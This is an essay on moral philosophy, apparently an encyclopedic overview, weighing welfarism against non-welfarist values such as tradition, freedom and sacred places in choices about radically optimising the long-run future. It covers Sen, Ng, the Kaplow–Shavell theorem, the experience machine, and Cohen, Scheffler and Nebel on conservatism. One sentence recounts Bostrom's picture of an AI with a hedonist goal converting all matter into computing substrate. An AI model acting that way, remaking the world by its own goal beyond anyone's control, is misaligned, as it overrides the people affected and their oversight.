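# Tradition, freedom and sacred places against welfare in deciding the long-run future

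## Welfare, the values it leaves out, and optimisation on a cosmic scale

Welfare is how well a life goes for the being who lives it. Nearly every moral theory gives welfare some weight, and some hold that nothing else ultimately matters. Many people also care about traditions, freedom and sacred places, and would deny that these matter only because they make lives better. Such values usually conflict with welfare on an ordinary scale, as when a mine would destroy a burial ground, or when the convenience of a common language threatens the survival of a small one. The conflict is more extreme in debates over the long-run future. A civilisation with good enough technology might one day carry out a radical optimisation, which means rearranging matter so that it scores as highly as possible on some standard of value. If that standard includes only welfare, it gives no reason to preserve anything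 else except for its effect on welfare.

Suppose a technology could transform the solar system so that it held far more welfare than it does now. The people alive today would have long and excellent lives, and so would a huge number of new beings. But the work would use all the matter in the solar system, including the Earth. It would destroy every temple, grave and pilgrimage road, and end every practice that depends on a particular place or on a community staying roughly as it is. Should the people in charge go ahead?

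If the facts are as described, someone who thinks that only welfare matters has an easy answer. Others would see a loss here and ask whether the extra welfare is large enough to justify it. Some would refuse to weigh the loss against the welfare at all.

### Accounts of welfare, and welfarism

What the technology would build depends on what welfare consists of. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, describes philosophers' three main accounts of welfare. On the hedonist account, welfare is a matter of good and bad conscious experiences. On the preference account, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The objective list account adds goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, which improve a life beyond the pleasure they bring.

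At present the choice between these accounts makes little practical difference. Money, schooling and health help people on all three, and the objective goods that people want mostly make them happier too. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the accounts only happen to agree under present circumstances, and would probably diverge for a civilisation able to design new kinds of beings. They imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which live in bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. A hedonist could think that future close to ideal, while on an objective list theory it might lack almost everything of value. A hedonist might also regard a future of striving, friendship and understanding as a huge waste of resources that could have run happiness machines.

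Someone who believes that only welfare matters can still be appalled by the conversion of the solar system, because she may think the planners are wrong about what welfare is.

Welfarism is the belief that only welfare matters to how good an outcome is. The economist Amartya Sen brought the term into current use in the 1970s. In *Equality of What?*, a lecture given at Stanford, Sen (1979) defined it as the view that one can judge a state of affairs "entirely by the goodness of the utilities in that state". Economists use "utility" to mean an individual's welfare, and the term leaves open which account of welfare is right. Utilitarianism is a special case of welfarism that adds the claim that the sum of the utilities is what counts. A welfarist can instead care a great deal about how welfare is spread, for example by looking only at the worst-off person.

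Welfarism is also distinct from consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Sen (1979), in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, set out to criticise utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism, so he evidently thought that one could judge acts by their outcomes and still count more than welfare in those outcomes. John Hicks, one of the founders of modern welfare economics, had already made a similar break with welfarism in the late 1950s, according to Suzumura (2016) in *Pigou's "Old" Welfare Economics, Hicks's Farewell to Welfarism, and Sen's Non-Consequentialist Economics*.

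Sen's definition gives a handy test. Take two outcomes in which every being has exactly the same level of welfare, and let a thousand-year-old shrine stand in one of them and not in the other. A welfarist has to call the two outcomes equally good. Anyone who thinks that the outcome with the shrine is better holds a non-welfarist value, meaning a value that counts in its own right and not only through anyone's welfare. (The test needs careful handling on the preference account. If somebody wants the shrine to stand, its loss lowers his welfare, and the example has to make that up to him in some other way before the comparison is fair.)

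### Three ways for a thing to matter

Most of the things people want to protect matter in several ways at once, which is why arguments about them easily go wrong. A pilgrimage site can matter as a means to welfare, because it brings trade to a poor valley and pilgrims come home calmer and with new friends. On some accounts of welfare, it can also matter as part of welfare. For a hedonist, the site is only a means, since only the experience of being there is part of anyone's good. On an objective list that includes worship, or contact with something older than oneself, praying at the site may be part of a good life. On the preference account, the site's survival may satisfy a pilgrim's wish even if he never goes back or learns what became of it. The site can also matter apart from welfare. Someone who thinks this would regret its destruction even if every pilgrim, present and future, had an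 equally good life without it.

A language is similar. Its speakers use it to trade, joke and explain their symptoms to a doctor, but any common language would serve these purposes. Speaking it well and knowing its songs and literature may also be part of what makes their lives good. Even if the last speakers' grandchildren live contentedly in another language and miss nothing, a person may still think the world lost something when the old one died out.

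Some people also value freedom apart from its effect on welfare. Suppose a woman takes up a hard trade when she could have had an easy one. Her freedom to choose can serve her welfare, because people tend to know their own tastes better than planners do, and autonomy is a plausible item on a list of objective goods. But suppose somebody overrules her for her own good and is right, so that her life goes better on every account of welfare, even after allowing for the autonomy she lost. Anyone who thinks that something has still gone wrong cares about freedom apart from welfare. They need not think that the outcome is worse. Sen's definition is about the goodness of outcomes, so a person could accept it while holding that nobody may bring about even a better outcome by such means. Philosophers call such a limit a side constraint, rather than a further goal to promote.

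Something has non-welfarist value only if it matters apart from welfare. This is different from having "final value", the philosophers' term for the value a thing has for its own sake. Pleasure has final value for a hedonist, and friendship may have it on an objective-list theory of welfare, but both values are compatible with welfarism.

In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (1990), a defence of both views, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng treats knowledge similarly. He grants that knowledge is useful and that it contributes directly to welfare by satisfying our curiosity, but he denies that it is good apart from these benefits. The non-welfarist goods most common in the literature are of a similar kind. *Non-wellbeing sources of value*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists knowledge, beauty and diversity. Traditions and sacred places fit awkwardly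 on such a list because people can create more knowledge or beauty, but someone attached to a particular shrine does not usually want more shrines.

### Being valuable and being valued

The claim that something is valuable differs from the claim that people value it. The second is about people's attitudes, and a survey could establish it. A future civilisation could respect a thing's value without respecting those attitudes, or the reverse.

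Planners who are convinced that no place is sacred might still leave a holy mountain alone, because they think believers have a claim to have their convictions respected, even if those convictions are mistaken. This reason depends on people valuing the mountain, so it may no longer apply once the last believer dies. Planners who think the mountain is valuable in itself would still have a reason to preserve it, and might do so even if everyone had forgotten why people once climbed it.

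The difference becomes sharper if attitudes are easy to change. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that future people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. If all that counts is that nobody's present attachments go unmet, a civilisation could meet that standard by removing the attachments. Anyone who finds this unsatisfactory has to say either that the objects of attachment were valuable anyway, or that the attitudes people held before the change still count to some extent after it.

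Welfarists can also take account of what people value by counting their preferences, but they differ in how far they do so. Ng, who uses "welfare" to mean happiness, prefers a welfarism of happiness to a welfarism of preferences. In his view, a person's preferences can depart from her own happiness through ignorance, concern for the welfare of others, or what he calls irrationality, which covers every remaining case. By this classification, a pilgrim who knowingly gives up some happiness to keep a shrine standing, and not for the sake of anyone else's happiness, has an irrational preference. Ng would usually respect such preferences on practical, liberal grounds, but at the fundamental level he would count only happiness.

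### Objective functions, and linear and bounded value

An objective function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. To optimise is to look through the outcomes one could bring about and choose the one with the highest number. Ng writes welfarism as

W = w(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

where W is the goodness of the outcome and u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the n individuals in it. Utilitarianism is the version in which w simply adds them up. The shrine test can be read straight off the formula: if two outcomes have the same utilities, they have the same W, whatever else is in them. A non-welfarist who wants an objective function has to put something besides utilities inside the brackets.

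The form of the function does not dictate which values go into it. Suzumura quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who allowed it to express the ethical beliefs of a benevolent despot, a misanthrope or God, as long as those beliefs consistently ranked every pair of options, with ties allowed. The beliefs of people who refuse to compare a sacred place with welfare do not meet this requirement.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define what it means to say that one future is, for example, twice as good as another. On their definition, future A is more than twice as good as future B if a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of B. Ranking outcomes this way does not commit anyone to always producing the best one, so people who believe in side constraints can use these comparisons too.

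A value is linear if it grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it, without limit, so that twice as many stars give twice as much value. A bounded value approaches a ceiling, so that further resources eventually add almost nothing. As a made-up example, suppose that devoting r star systems to some good produces a value of r/(r + 1). One system gives half of the maximum value and 99 systems give 99 per cent of it, so all the other systems in the universe could add at most the remaining 1 per cent.

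The two kinds of value lead to very different choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, living on a restored Earth or beyond it if they choose. They compare a guarantee of that future with a gamble that has a 0.001 per cent chance of producing a near-best future on the largest scale and otherwise ends in extinction. On linear views, the gamble is vastly more valuable because the utopia stays within the solar system. They acknowledge that this verdict can seem fanatical. If value is bounded and its ceiling is low enough, the guarantee is much better.

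Linear value also favours repetition. If each parcel of resources contributes independently to the total, the best outcome contains as many copies as possible of whichever arrangement yields the most value per unit of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave open whether that arrangement is the size of a planet or is a brief experience of bliss on a computer no bigger than a sugar cube.

For a hedonist, the ideal arrangement of matter is hedonium, which is organised to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay, and some writers use "utilitronium" more broadly for whatever a given form of utilitarianism would most want to produce. In *Science AMA series*, an online question session, Nick Bostrom pictured an AI with hedonism as its final goal, which might first turn matter into the best possible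 computing material and then use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. Such minds would need memory, speech or ritual only if these were efficient ways of producing pleasure. The other accounts of welfare would favour a different arrangement, perhaps a society of friends and scholars, but it would still be unlikely to resemble any existing tradition, because traditions developed through history and nobody selected them for how much welfare they produce.

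### The size of the reachable universe

Any civilisation starting from Earth could rearrange only a limited amount of matter. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, defines the affectable universe as everything that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach. This region is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, so light sent towards a sufficiently distant galaxy never arrives. Ord gives its radius as 16.5 billion light years. It holds less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can observe, and that share is shrinking. Cosmologists call the boundary the event horizon, and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it. Spacecraft would reach less than this region because they travel slower than light.

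Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the affectable universe contains 20 billion galaxies. Our own galaxy has over 100 billion stars according to NASA's *The Milky Way*, and Space.com's *How many stars are in the Milky Way?* reports an estimate of 100 to 400 billion from Jos de Bruijne, who works on the European Space Agency's galaxy-mapping mission Gaia. If the average galaxy has 100 billion stars, about 2 × 10²¹ stars are within reach. Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues (2005), in *A Map of the Universe*, also give about 2 × 10²¹ as the number of stars that our radio signals will ever pass. All of this assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord warns that this is not settled science, and that we would have to recalculate the limits if the model turned out to be wrong.

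On a linear view, the value of the future depends almost entirely on these numbers. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, if the remaining galaxies were not put to extremely good use. Counted by stars, the solar system is a far smaller share, about one part in 2 × 10²¹, and it contains every human tradition and sacred place.

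## The view that only welfare matters in the end

A welfarist believes that temples, dying languages and civil liberties can make an outcome better only by making somebody's life better. She can still love them as much as anyone does and vote to protect them.

### Ng's defence

Ng starts with a world that never contains any conscious beings. He thinks nothing that happens there matters morally, because nobody is there to perceive it. He then says the same of a world whose inhabitants are conscious but can never feel happy or miserable. Our world differs from that one in containing happiness and unhappiness, so he concludes that whatever matters morally here must matter because of its effects on those feelings.

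Ng supports the middle step with an example about lying. He imagines a world where people lie to amuse each other, much as we tell jokes, and nobody suffers for it. They think lying is good, while we think it is bad. He then removes from both worlds every capacity for happiness and unhappiness, along with all memory of how things used to be, and adjusts the details until the two worlds are identical. If lying kept its old moral standing in each, the same act in the same circumstances would be both good and bad. Ng avoids this contradiction by saying that lying has no moral standing in either world.

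The final step, from a world without feelings to ours, is the easiest to resist. Ng assumes that if something affects no feelings in our world, it is morally no different from the same thing in a world without feelings. A non-welfarist would deny this. It may be true that nothing has value unless feeling beings exist, and also true that once they exist, a shrine's value depends partly on its age and history. Ng grants that facts alone cannot disprove a basic value judgement, so he can only hope to persuade.

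Some people would also reject his starting point. In a familiar case from environmental ethics, the last sentient being on Earth is about to die and could set off a device that would destroy all the remaining plants. No sentient life will ever evolve there again. Many people feel it would be wrong to set off the device. A welfarist has to call the act harmless, though she can add that only a disturbingly callous person would want to do it, and that such a person would be dangerous in ordinary life. This explains why we would think badly of the person, but not why someone might be just as sorry if lightning set off the device.

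Ng argues mostly by taking supposed counterexamples and finding welfare behind them. Someone asked why free speech is good may answer that it deters dictatorship. If the questioner keeps asking why that is good, Ng expects most people to end up talking about welfare. But a thing can matter both for its effects and for itself. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, an online discussion, gives the example of a writer who takes ibuprofen for a headache while working on a blog post. He values the pain relief for its own sake, but it need not be his only reason for taking the pill. Similarly, a defender of free speech can agree that it makes people happier without agreeing that happiness is all she cares about.

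Ng puts his diagnosis of the counterexamples in a formula. At any given time, he says, we seem to be pursuing something like

O = f(w₁, …, wₙ, p₁, …, pₘ)

where the w's are the welfare levels of the n individuals and the p's measure how well people are observing m moral principles or rights. One of the p's could be how faithfully a community keeps up its rituals. In Ng's view, the p's belong in the formula only because observing these principles now raises people's welfare later. Once we add up welfare over all of time, we have already counted that contribution, and the p's should drop out:

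W = ∫ w(w₁(t), …, wₙ(t)) dt

To keep them in would be to mistake a means for a basic value.

This view leaves room for a good deal of protection. Ng observes that people who adopt a principle for its benefits tend to end up valuing it for its own sake, so that breaking it upsets them. He counts their distress as a harm, along with the risk that suspending one principle will weaken people's respect for others. He allows that it may be best in politics to treat rights "as if they are sacred". A welfarist government could therefore guard an ancient shrine quite strictly, though it would want to check from time to time whether the protection was still doing any good. Some traditions fail that test badly. For centuries many Chinese families held that a widow should never remarry, however young she was, and the rule caused a great deal of misery.

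Ng distrusts any intuition that something besides welfare matters if it persists after all the effects on welfare have been counted. Such an intuition may come from ignorance of the consequences, or from a sentiment that helped our ancestors survive but does not always promote welfare. An obvious objection is that evolution also gave us our liking for pleasure. Ng would presumably answer that he knows pleasure is good because he enjoys it, and needs no theory to establish this. His experience is a good reason to think that happiness matters, but it does not show that only happiness matters.

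Two of Ng's examples show where the disagreement lies. In one, a prosperous people and a poor people live on planets light years apart and can never help or teach each other. If they learned of each other's existence, the prosperous would grieve for the poor, and the poor would resent their poverty. Ng concludes that this knowledge would be bad. Someone who values both knowledge and happiness could agree, since she may think the unhappiness outweighs the knowledge. They disagree when the net loss of welfare is small or zero. Ng would still call the knowledge undesirable if it left the two peoples even slightly worse off, and he would be indifferent if its effects on welfare cancelled out. She could be glad in both cases that they know the truth.

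In the other example, the Devil offers each person ten extra years of life in return for becoming sterile. Everyone accepts, and humanity dies out in about a century. Ng thinks that no right to make contracts could justify this. He adds that if we uphold a right except when the results are disastrous, it is illogical to call that right independent of welfare. This seems too quick, because a promise can bind us for reasons other than welfare even if we may break it to save a life. The example does count against absolute rights, and against letting a tradition stand however much it harms future people.

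### The theorem of Kaplow and Shavell

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who work on the economics of law at Harvard, make a more general argument that governments should judge legal policies only by their effects on people's well-being. The Pareto principle states that if everyone strictly prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better. In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000), Kaplow and Shavell report that every leading notion of fairness they examined could conflict with this principle. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), they prove that the same is true of any method of assessing policy that gives weight to something other than well-being.

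Suppose a planner has an objective function F that depends on something besides individuals' utilities. The proof has four steps.

1. There must be two outcomes in which each person has exactly the same utility but F gives different numbers. Call them Shrine and No Shrine, and let F(Shrine) be the higher number.
2. Choose some good that everyone wants more of, such as food, and give each person in No Shrine a little extra. Call the result No Shrine Plus. Everyone is better off there than in No Shrine, and therefore also better off than in Shrine.
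3. Assume that F is continuous in this good, which means that a small enough change in the amount of food changes F by as little as we like. We can then make the gift so small that F changes by less than the gap between Shrine and No Shrine.
4. F(Shrine) is therefore still higher than F(No Shrine Plus), although every single person prefers No Shrine Plus. The planner has violated the Pareto principle.

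Suppose there are 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 5, and the planner adds 10 to their total welfare if the shrine is standing. Shrine then scores 5,010 and No Shrine scores 5,000. If the extra food raises each person's welfare by 0.005, No Shrine Plus scores 5,005. The planner still chooses Shrine, even though everyone would be better off in No Shrine Plus.

The proof draws out a consequence of what the non-welfarist already believed, that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone. It makes her position less comfortable because she must prefer the shrine even in some cases where everybody would rather have the food, and not only in the harmless-sounding cases where nobody is worse off for it. She can keep the sacrifice small by giving the shrine little weight. In the example, she would stop insisting on it once the gain reached 0.01 per person. Or she could give up the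 Pareto principle, as Sen did after finding that it clashed with individual liberty.

She could also reject continuity, for example by ranking outcomes by total welfare and using the shrine only to break exact ties. She would never violate the Pareto principle, because the smallest gift of food would reverse her preference for Shrine. But she could never justify even a tiny loss of welfare for the shrine's sake, and exact ties will hardly ever occur in choices about billions of lives. Refusing to compare the shrine with welfare does not help either. A planner who refuses has no function F, so the proof does not apply to her, but she still has to deny that No Shrine Plus is better than Shrine, which violates the Pareto principle.

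The main published objection concerns the meaning of "welfarist". Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment with the same title as the original article, accepted that the theorem is valid for one society with one set of utility functions. They pointed out that social choice theorists usually also require the rule that turns utilities into a social ranking to be the same for every possible set of utility functions. For example, a method that ranks outcomes by total welfare in monarchies and by the welfare of the worst-off person in republics uses only welfare within each society, but it is not welfarist in this stronger sense. The theorem would need further assumptions to rule out such methods.

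Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied, again under the original title, that the point was correct but irrelevant to their purpose. The principles they had in mind already give weight to things other than utility within a single society. People who believe that the punishment should fit the crime, for instance, prefer a regime where punishments always fit to one where they never do, even if utilities are identical in both. The reply works equally well against defenders of shrines, who want a particular shrine to stand in a particular society and are not proposing to switch between welfarist formulas according to a country's monuments.

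Another limitation matters more for the long-run future: the proof compares how the same people fare in two outcomes, but choices on a cosmic scale nearly always change who exists. If a civilisation converts the solar system, it creates a vast number of beings who would otherwise never have lived and prevents the births of others. Most of these beings exist in only one of the outcomes, so we cannot say that they all prefer one to the other. The people already alive exist in both, but they would have to be unanimous, and those who love the Earth as it is would probably object.

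A welfarist can repair part of this by comparing positions instead of persons. If two outcomes have equally many people, we can rank each population from the worst-off to the best-off and call an outcome better if every position in it is higher. The proof then works even if the outcomes contain different people. For unequal numbers, we might follow Ng, who treats an unborn person as similar to a person with zero utility. On his view, creating someone with a welfare of x is as good as raising an existing person from zero to x, if nobody else is affected. Many philosophers reject this, so a version of the theorem that relied on it would persuade only those who accept it. Even if we accepted Ng's view, the Pareto principle could not settle a choice in which some people gain and others lose.

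Still, a non-welfarist cannot ignore the theorem just because she is thinking about galaxies. If she also thinks the shrine matters in a choice affecting only the villagers beside it, the proof applies to that choice. To avoid the theorem entirely, she would have to give tradition weight only when comparing different populations, perhaps as a reason to want descendants who carry on our way of life. That view is possible, but strange for somebody whose concern began with a particular shrine.

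### Beauty and the fitting response to it

Other arguments against welfarism begin with admiration. Someone standing below a great waterfall may be in awe of it, and awe seems a fitting response to a waterfall, though not to a puddle. She values the waterfall for its own sake, not for its usefulness. According to the argument, if it is fitting to value something for its own sake, then it is valuable for its own sake. A waterfall has no life that can go well or badly, so the argument concludes that something other than welfare has final value.

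Welfarists usually answer that a waterfall's value lies in people's appreciation of it. Not everyone thinks a universe full of waterfalls that nobody ever sees is better than an empty one, which suggests that most of the value depends on there being an observer. But a person in awe attends to the waterfall, not to her own state of mind. If only her experience were valuable, her awe would seem to be directed at the wrong thing.

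An objective-list theorist can answer more neatly that appreciating beauty is part of a good life, and that the waterfall is a component of this good whenever somebody appreciates it. The waterfall is then part of what is valuable, rather than just the cause of a pleasant feeling, but the value is still part of someone's welfare. A non-welfarist could similarly say that the value belongs to the waterfall itself but is realised only when someone observes it. The two views would recommend much the same things in practice, since neither gives a reason to preserve a waterfall that nobody will ever see.

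One can also doubt that something makes the outcome better just because it is fitting to admire it. A chess player may admire a brilliant sacrifice in a century-old game without believing that the universe is better for containing it, or that we should fill other planets with computers playing brilliant games. If admiration can be fitting in that way, it does not commit us to protecting whatever deserves it. This reply seems weaker for things we can lose. People who admire a cathedral usually think its destruction would be bad, even if they do not plan to go back.

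### How much an objective list can absorb

The waterfall also raises the question of whether a convincing imitation would be good enough. The best-known test is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which can give a person any experiences she likes. While connected, she believes she is writing a great novel or making friends, but she is actually floating in a tank. Most people say they would not want to spend their lives in it, even if the experiences were better than those they could otherwise expect.

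Crisp explains in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* that hedonists think pleasure is good only because it is pleasant. They therefore have to regard a life in the experience machine as no worse for the person living it than a life outside with the same balance of pleasure over pain. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble counts the machine among three influential objections that have left hedonism with relatively few advocates. He bases his own defence on an "experience requirement", that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what her experiences are like. Hedonists who accept this have to explain away our reluctance to enter the machine. They might say that we worry about it breaking down or feel bound to the people we would leave behind. They could also borrow Ng's point about inherited sentiments, since creatures content to lie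 still and enjoy themselves would have left few descendants.

The example is much less of a problem for welfarism in general. An objective-list theorist can say that life in the tank goes worse for the person in it because she has no friends, has not written a novel and is wrong about nearly everything in her life. The theorist can therefore reject the machine without accepting that anything besides welfare matters.

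If planners scanned a mountain shrine, demolished it, and sent pilgrims to a simulation so exact that no one ever noticed, a hedonist who accepts the experience requirement could not find any harm to the pilgrims. An objective-list theorist could, if her list includes contact with real things or with the actual past, because each pilgrim would lack something she believes she has. A preference theorist could too, because the pilgrims wanted to visit the mountain. A generous objective list can therefore accommodate many of the judgements that people use as objections to welfarism.

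The list cannot accommodate all of them, because it counts a good only as part of someone's life. If the last pilgrim has died and nobody will climb the mountain again, the list gives no reason to spare the shrine. It also tends to value kinds of things, such as friendship, rather than particular friendships. A civilisation could therefore supply its members with real places of worship and real shared customs without keeping any that exist now. G. A. Cohen objected to treating one valuable thing as replaceable by another in this way.

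A welfarist might respond by adding still more to the list of things that count as welfare. She could say, for example, that the builders of the shrine have better lives if it survives, even though they died a thousand years ago. If she does this for everything that people want to protect, no case will remain in which welfare is equal and something else differs. Welfarism would then have no counterexamples, but it would also no longer rule anything out.

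### Beings who would lose nothing

Ng's defence is most convincing for people as they are. They resent being ordered about, grieve when a holy place is destroyed, and trust each other less after the authorities break a solemn promise. As long as this is true, a welfarist has good reasons to protect freedom and tradition, and she can usually explain away examples in which her view seems to require violating them.

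All these reasons depend on the psychology of the beings concerned, which a technologically advanced civilisation could choose. It could create beings like Moorhouse and MacAskill's happiness machines, and give them no wish to decide anything for themselves and no attachment to any place or custom. Unlike the person in Nozick's tank, they need not have any false beliefs, and they would have no wish for freedom to suppress. If tradition and freedom matter only as means to happiness, these beings lack nothing important.

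The long-run effects that Ng relies on would then favour the conversion. Protecting a shrine may keep present people happy and preserve their trust in one another, but a planner who adds up welfare over all of time must weigh this against all the welfare that beings with no use for shrines could get from the same matter. Ng accepts that existing people may favour their own interests and have only some concern for people who might exist later. On that basis, the present generation could keep its holy places for as long as it cared about them. When a choice affects only people in the far future, however, he sees no reason for partiality and would maximise total utility.

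An objective-list welfarist is better placed to defend freedom. She can say that beings without autonomy have worse lives, whether or not they mind, and she can refuse to fill the universe with them. But she may have to accept them if they need few enough resources. Suppose that each contented mind without autonomy has a tenth of the welfare of a free person and uses a hundredth of the resources. If she adds up welfare, the same resources produce ten times as much of it when used for minds without autonomy. She could avoid this conclusion by holding that no number of such minds adds up to one free life. As for tradition, she has reason to want future people to have customs and places that mean something to them, but these could all be new.

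## The view that existing things and traditions should be kept even when better ones could replace them

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended the view that there is reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even when a more valuable one could take its place. On this view, it could be a mistake for a civilisation to replace all its customs and holy places with slightly better ones, though an objective-list welfarist would have little objection. This conservatism about value has little to do with party politics. Cohen was a socialist who, as McPherson notes in *Existential Conservatism*, accused political Conservatives of conserving injustice.

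### Cohen's case for the particular thing

Suppose a sculptor can make a new statue only by destroying an old one, and the new one will be somewhat better. She should go ahead if all that matters is how much beauty the world contains, but Cohen thinks she would be mistreating the old statue by valuing it only as a "vessel of aesthetic value". Someone who cares about the statue itself has a reason to regret its destruction, even if its replacement is better.

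Cohen also makes the point with numbers, which we can apply to a town with one chapel worth 5 units of value. The town can add a second chapel worth 5 without giving anything up, or knock down the first and build one worth 10. The total is 10 either way, so anyone who counts only the total has to be indifferent, while a conservative prefers to keep the first chapel and add the second.

Cohen calls this attitude particular valuing, and distinguishes it from personal valuing, in which someone values a thing because of its special relation to her, even if it isn't worth much in itself. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, mentions the pencil eraser that Cohen was attached to although he didn't think it especially valuable. A visitor may show particular valuing by cherishing a shrine as a fine old building, while a villager may value it personally because her parents married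 there.

Cohen's remaining idea is that we must accept some things as given, and not shape everything to our own requirements. McPherson quotes his remark that an attitude of "universal mastery over everything" is repugnant and, at the limit, insane. Of Cohen's ideas, this one bears most directly on radical optimisation, but he said little about it because he thought it too deep for the essay. McPherson tries to develop it. He argues that if nothing in the world is important enough to limit our choices, the choices stop seeming important too, so we have to appreciate some things as they are before we have anything worth choosing. He accepts that the given world also contains evils that we should fight, which makes the idea hard to apply. It counts against remaking everything, but a civilisation could satisfy it by sparing almost any part of the world, and that part might not include the temples.

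None of this establishes how strong the bias should be. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007), a blog post recommending Cohen's essay, reports that he declined to say how far we should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths. Cohen's examples involve replacements that are only a little better. Someone could refuse to swap a statue for a slightly finer one and still give it up to save a city, so agreeing with Cohen about statues does not settle what to do about the solar system.

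### From caring about a thing to keeping it

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees that we should care about valuable things and not just about the amount of value in them, but doubts that this alone gives us a reason to keep them rather than replace them. Suppose you own one of Princess Diana's dresses and value it because it was hers. You lose it while acquiring another of her dresses, which you value just as much and for the same reason. You may have cared about the first dress itself, not just the amount of value in it. Even so, Nebel does not find it obvious that you have more to regret than if both dresses had been merely useful.

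The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who has also written on conservatism, makes a related point with the example of a painter called Jill, which Quigley retells. Jill cares about making particular paintings, and has no interest in how much art the world contains. She might destroy one of her canvases to make a new one that she knows will be worse. In doing so, she would be neither maximising value nor conserving anything.

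One could close the gap by giving existing things a bonus. Suppose a temple is worth 10 and gets 2 more because it exists. A replacement worth 11 would not justify demolishing it, but one worth 13 would. As Bader (2013) points out in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essay collection of that name, a new temple would get the bonus too once it exists, so the replacement worth 11 would then be worth 13. We should therefore dread the exchange beforehand, when it means losing 12 to gain 11, but be glad of it afterwards. Bader adds a case with two possible replacements, one worth 11 and the other 12.5. We should build only the better one, but if we wrongly build the one worth 11, it gains its bonus and we should not then replace it with the one worth 12.5.

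This change of attitude is perhaps less strange than Bader suggests. Parents who think they should have waited to have a child can be glad they did not, because they love the child they have. His question about bad things is harder to answer. If existing goods get a bonus, existing evils should presumably get a penalty. An evil of −10 then counts as −12, so replacing it with one of −11 looks like an improvement. The new evil soon counts as −13, and by the same reasoning we should replace it with one of −12. Repeating this would make things steadily worse until everyone is miserable.

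Bader concludes that Cohen should have protected things by saying that they have a status we must respect, not by adding to their value. This would prevent the slide into misery from starting, because we would owe loyalty to good things but nothing comparable to bad ones.

### Scheffler on attachment and tradition

Scheffler tries to derive the reason to conserve things from what it means to value them. McPherson quotes him asking what it could mean to value things and yet "to see no reason of any kind to sustain them". Scheffler distinguishes valuing a thing from believing that it is valuable. A person who dislikes opera can recognise that an opera house is valuable without minding much when it closes. A regular visitor who values it is attached to it and is hurt by its closure. Attachment requires acquaintance, so we can be attached to the existing opera house but not to a replacement that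 does not exist yet, however good we expect it to be.

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) extends this to the future of humanity. He thinks some of our strongest reasons for wanting people to exist and flourish long after us come from our wish to sustain what we already value, rather than from a duty to promote the good. If he is right, a future with plenty of welfare but nothing we now care about would give us much less to hope for. But these reasons depend on having our attachments, so a later generation that had lost them would have no reason of this kind to keep our temples.

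Scheffler discusses tradition separately, in an essay titled "The Normativity of Tradition". God and the Good Life's *Scheffler*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame, reprints long extracts. Scheffler begins with a dilemma. If someone follows a tradition just because people did so in the past, that seems to give them no reason to follow it, since people have done all sorts of things. If they follow it because it expresses good values, the values provide the reason, and mentioning the tradition adds nothing.

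He answers by listing seven kinds of reason that avoid the dilemma. A tradition coordinates what people do, saves them from having to work everything out from scratch, and stores the experience of many generations. It can make an ideal easier to live up to, as a fixed day of rest does for people who would otherwise always find something urgent to do. It can also be valuable in the way a library or a cathedral is. People may keep it up out of loyalty to those who cared about it before them, or because its values have become part of who they are. Some of these reasons apply with full force only to people inside the tradition, so an outsider can admire a fast without having any reason to take part in it.

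Scheffler also suggests that repetition comforts us because we are "homeless in time". We can make a home in a place where we belong and return to it, but no one can go back to last year. Someone who orders the same coffee in the same café every morning makes a small part of each day their own. A tradition can presumably do the same on a larger scale, since a person who lights a candle on the night her great-grandparents lit theirs is linked to times she could never visit.

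Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, objects that Scheffler explains why people act on traditional grounds but needs more to show that they are right to value tradition for its own sake. A welfarist can also accept much of the list. Coordination, stored experience and a feeling of being at home all make lives better, and a well-designed new custom could eventually provide them. Loyalty is harder to transfer to a new custom, because it is owed to particular people who cared about a particular practice.

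### Nebel's classification and his test cases

Nebel distinguishes three kinds of conservatism about value. Existential conservatism, his name for Cohen's view, gives us a reason to keep any existing thing that has final value. (McPherson uses the same phrase for an appreciative attitude to the world as we find it.) Attitudinal conservatism, Scheffler's view, applies to valuable things only if we value them. Object-affecting conservatism, Nebel's own proposal, applies to things that are worth caring about for their own sake, when their survival is good for them. He argues for it by raising four cases that are awkward for existential conservatism.

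A sandcastle may have final value, and we may be sorry when the tide washes it away. But we have no reason to preserve it forever, even if we could. Cohen might say that a permanent sandcastle would be less valuable. Nebel replies that anyone who lets it go for that reason seems to care more about its value than about the sandcastle, which is the mistake Cohen warned against.

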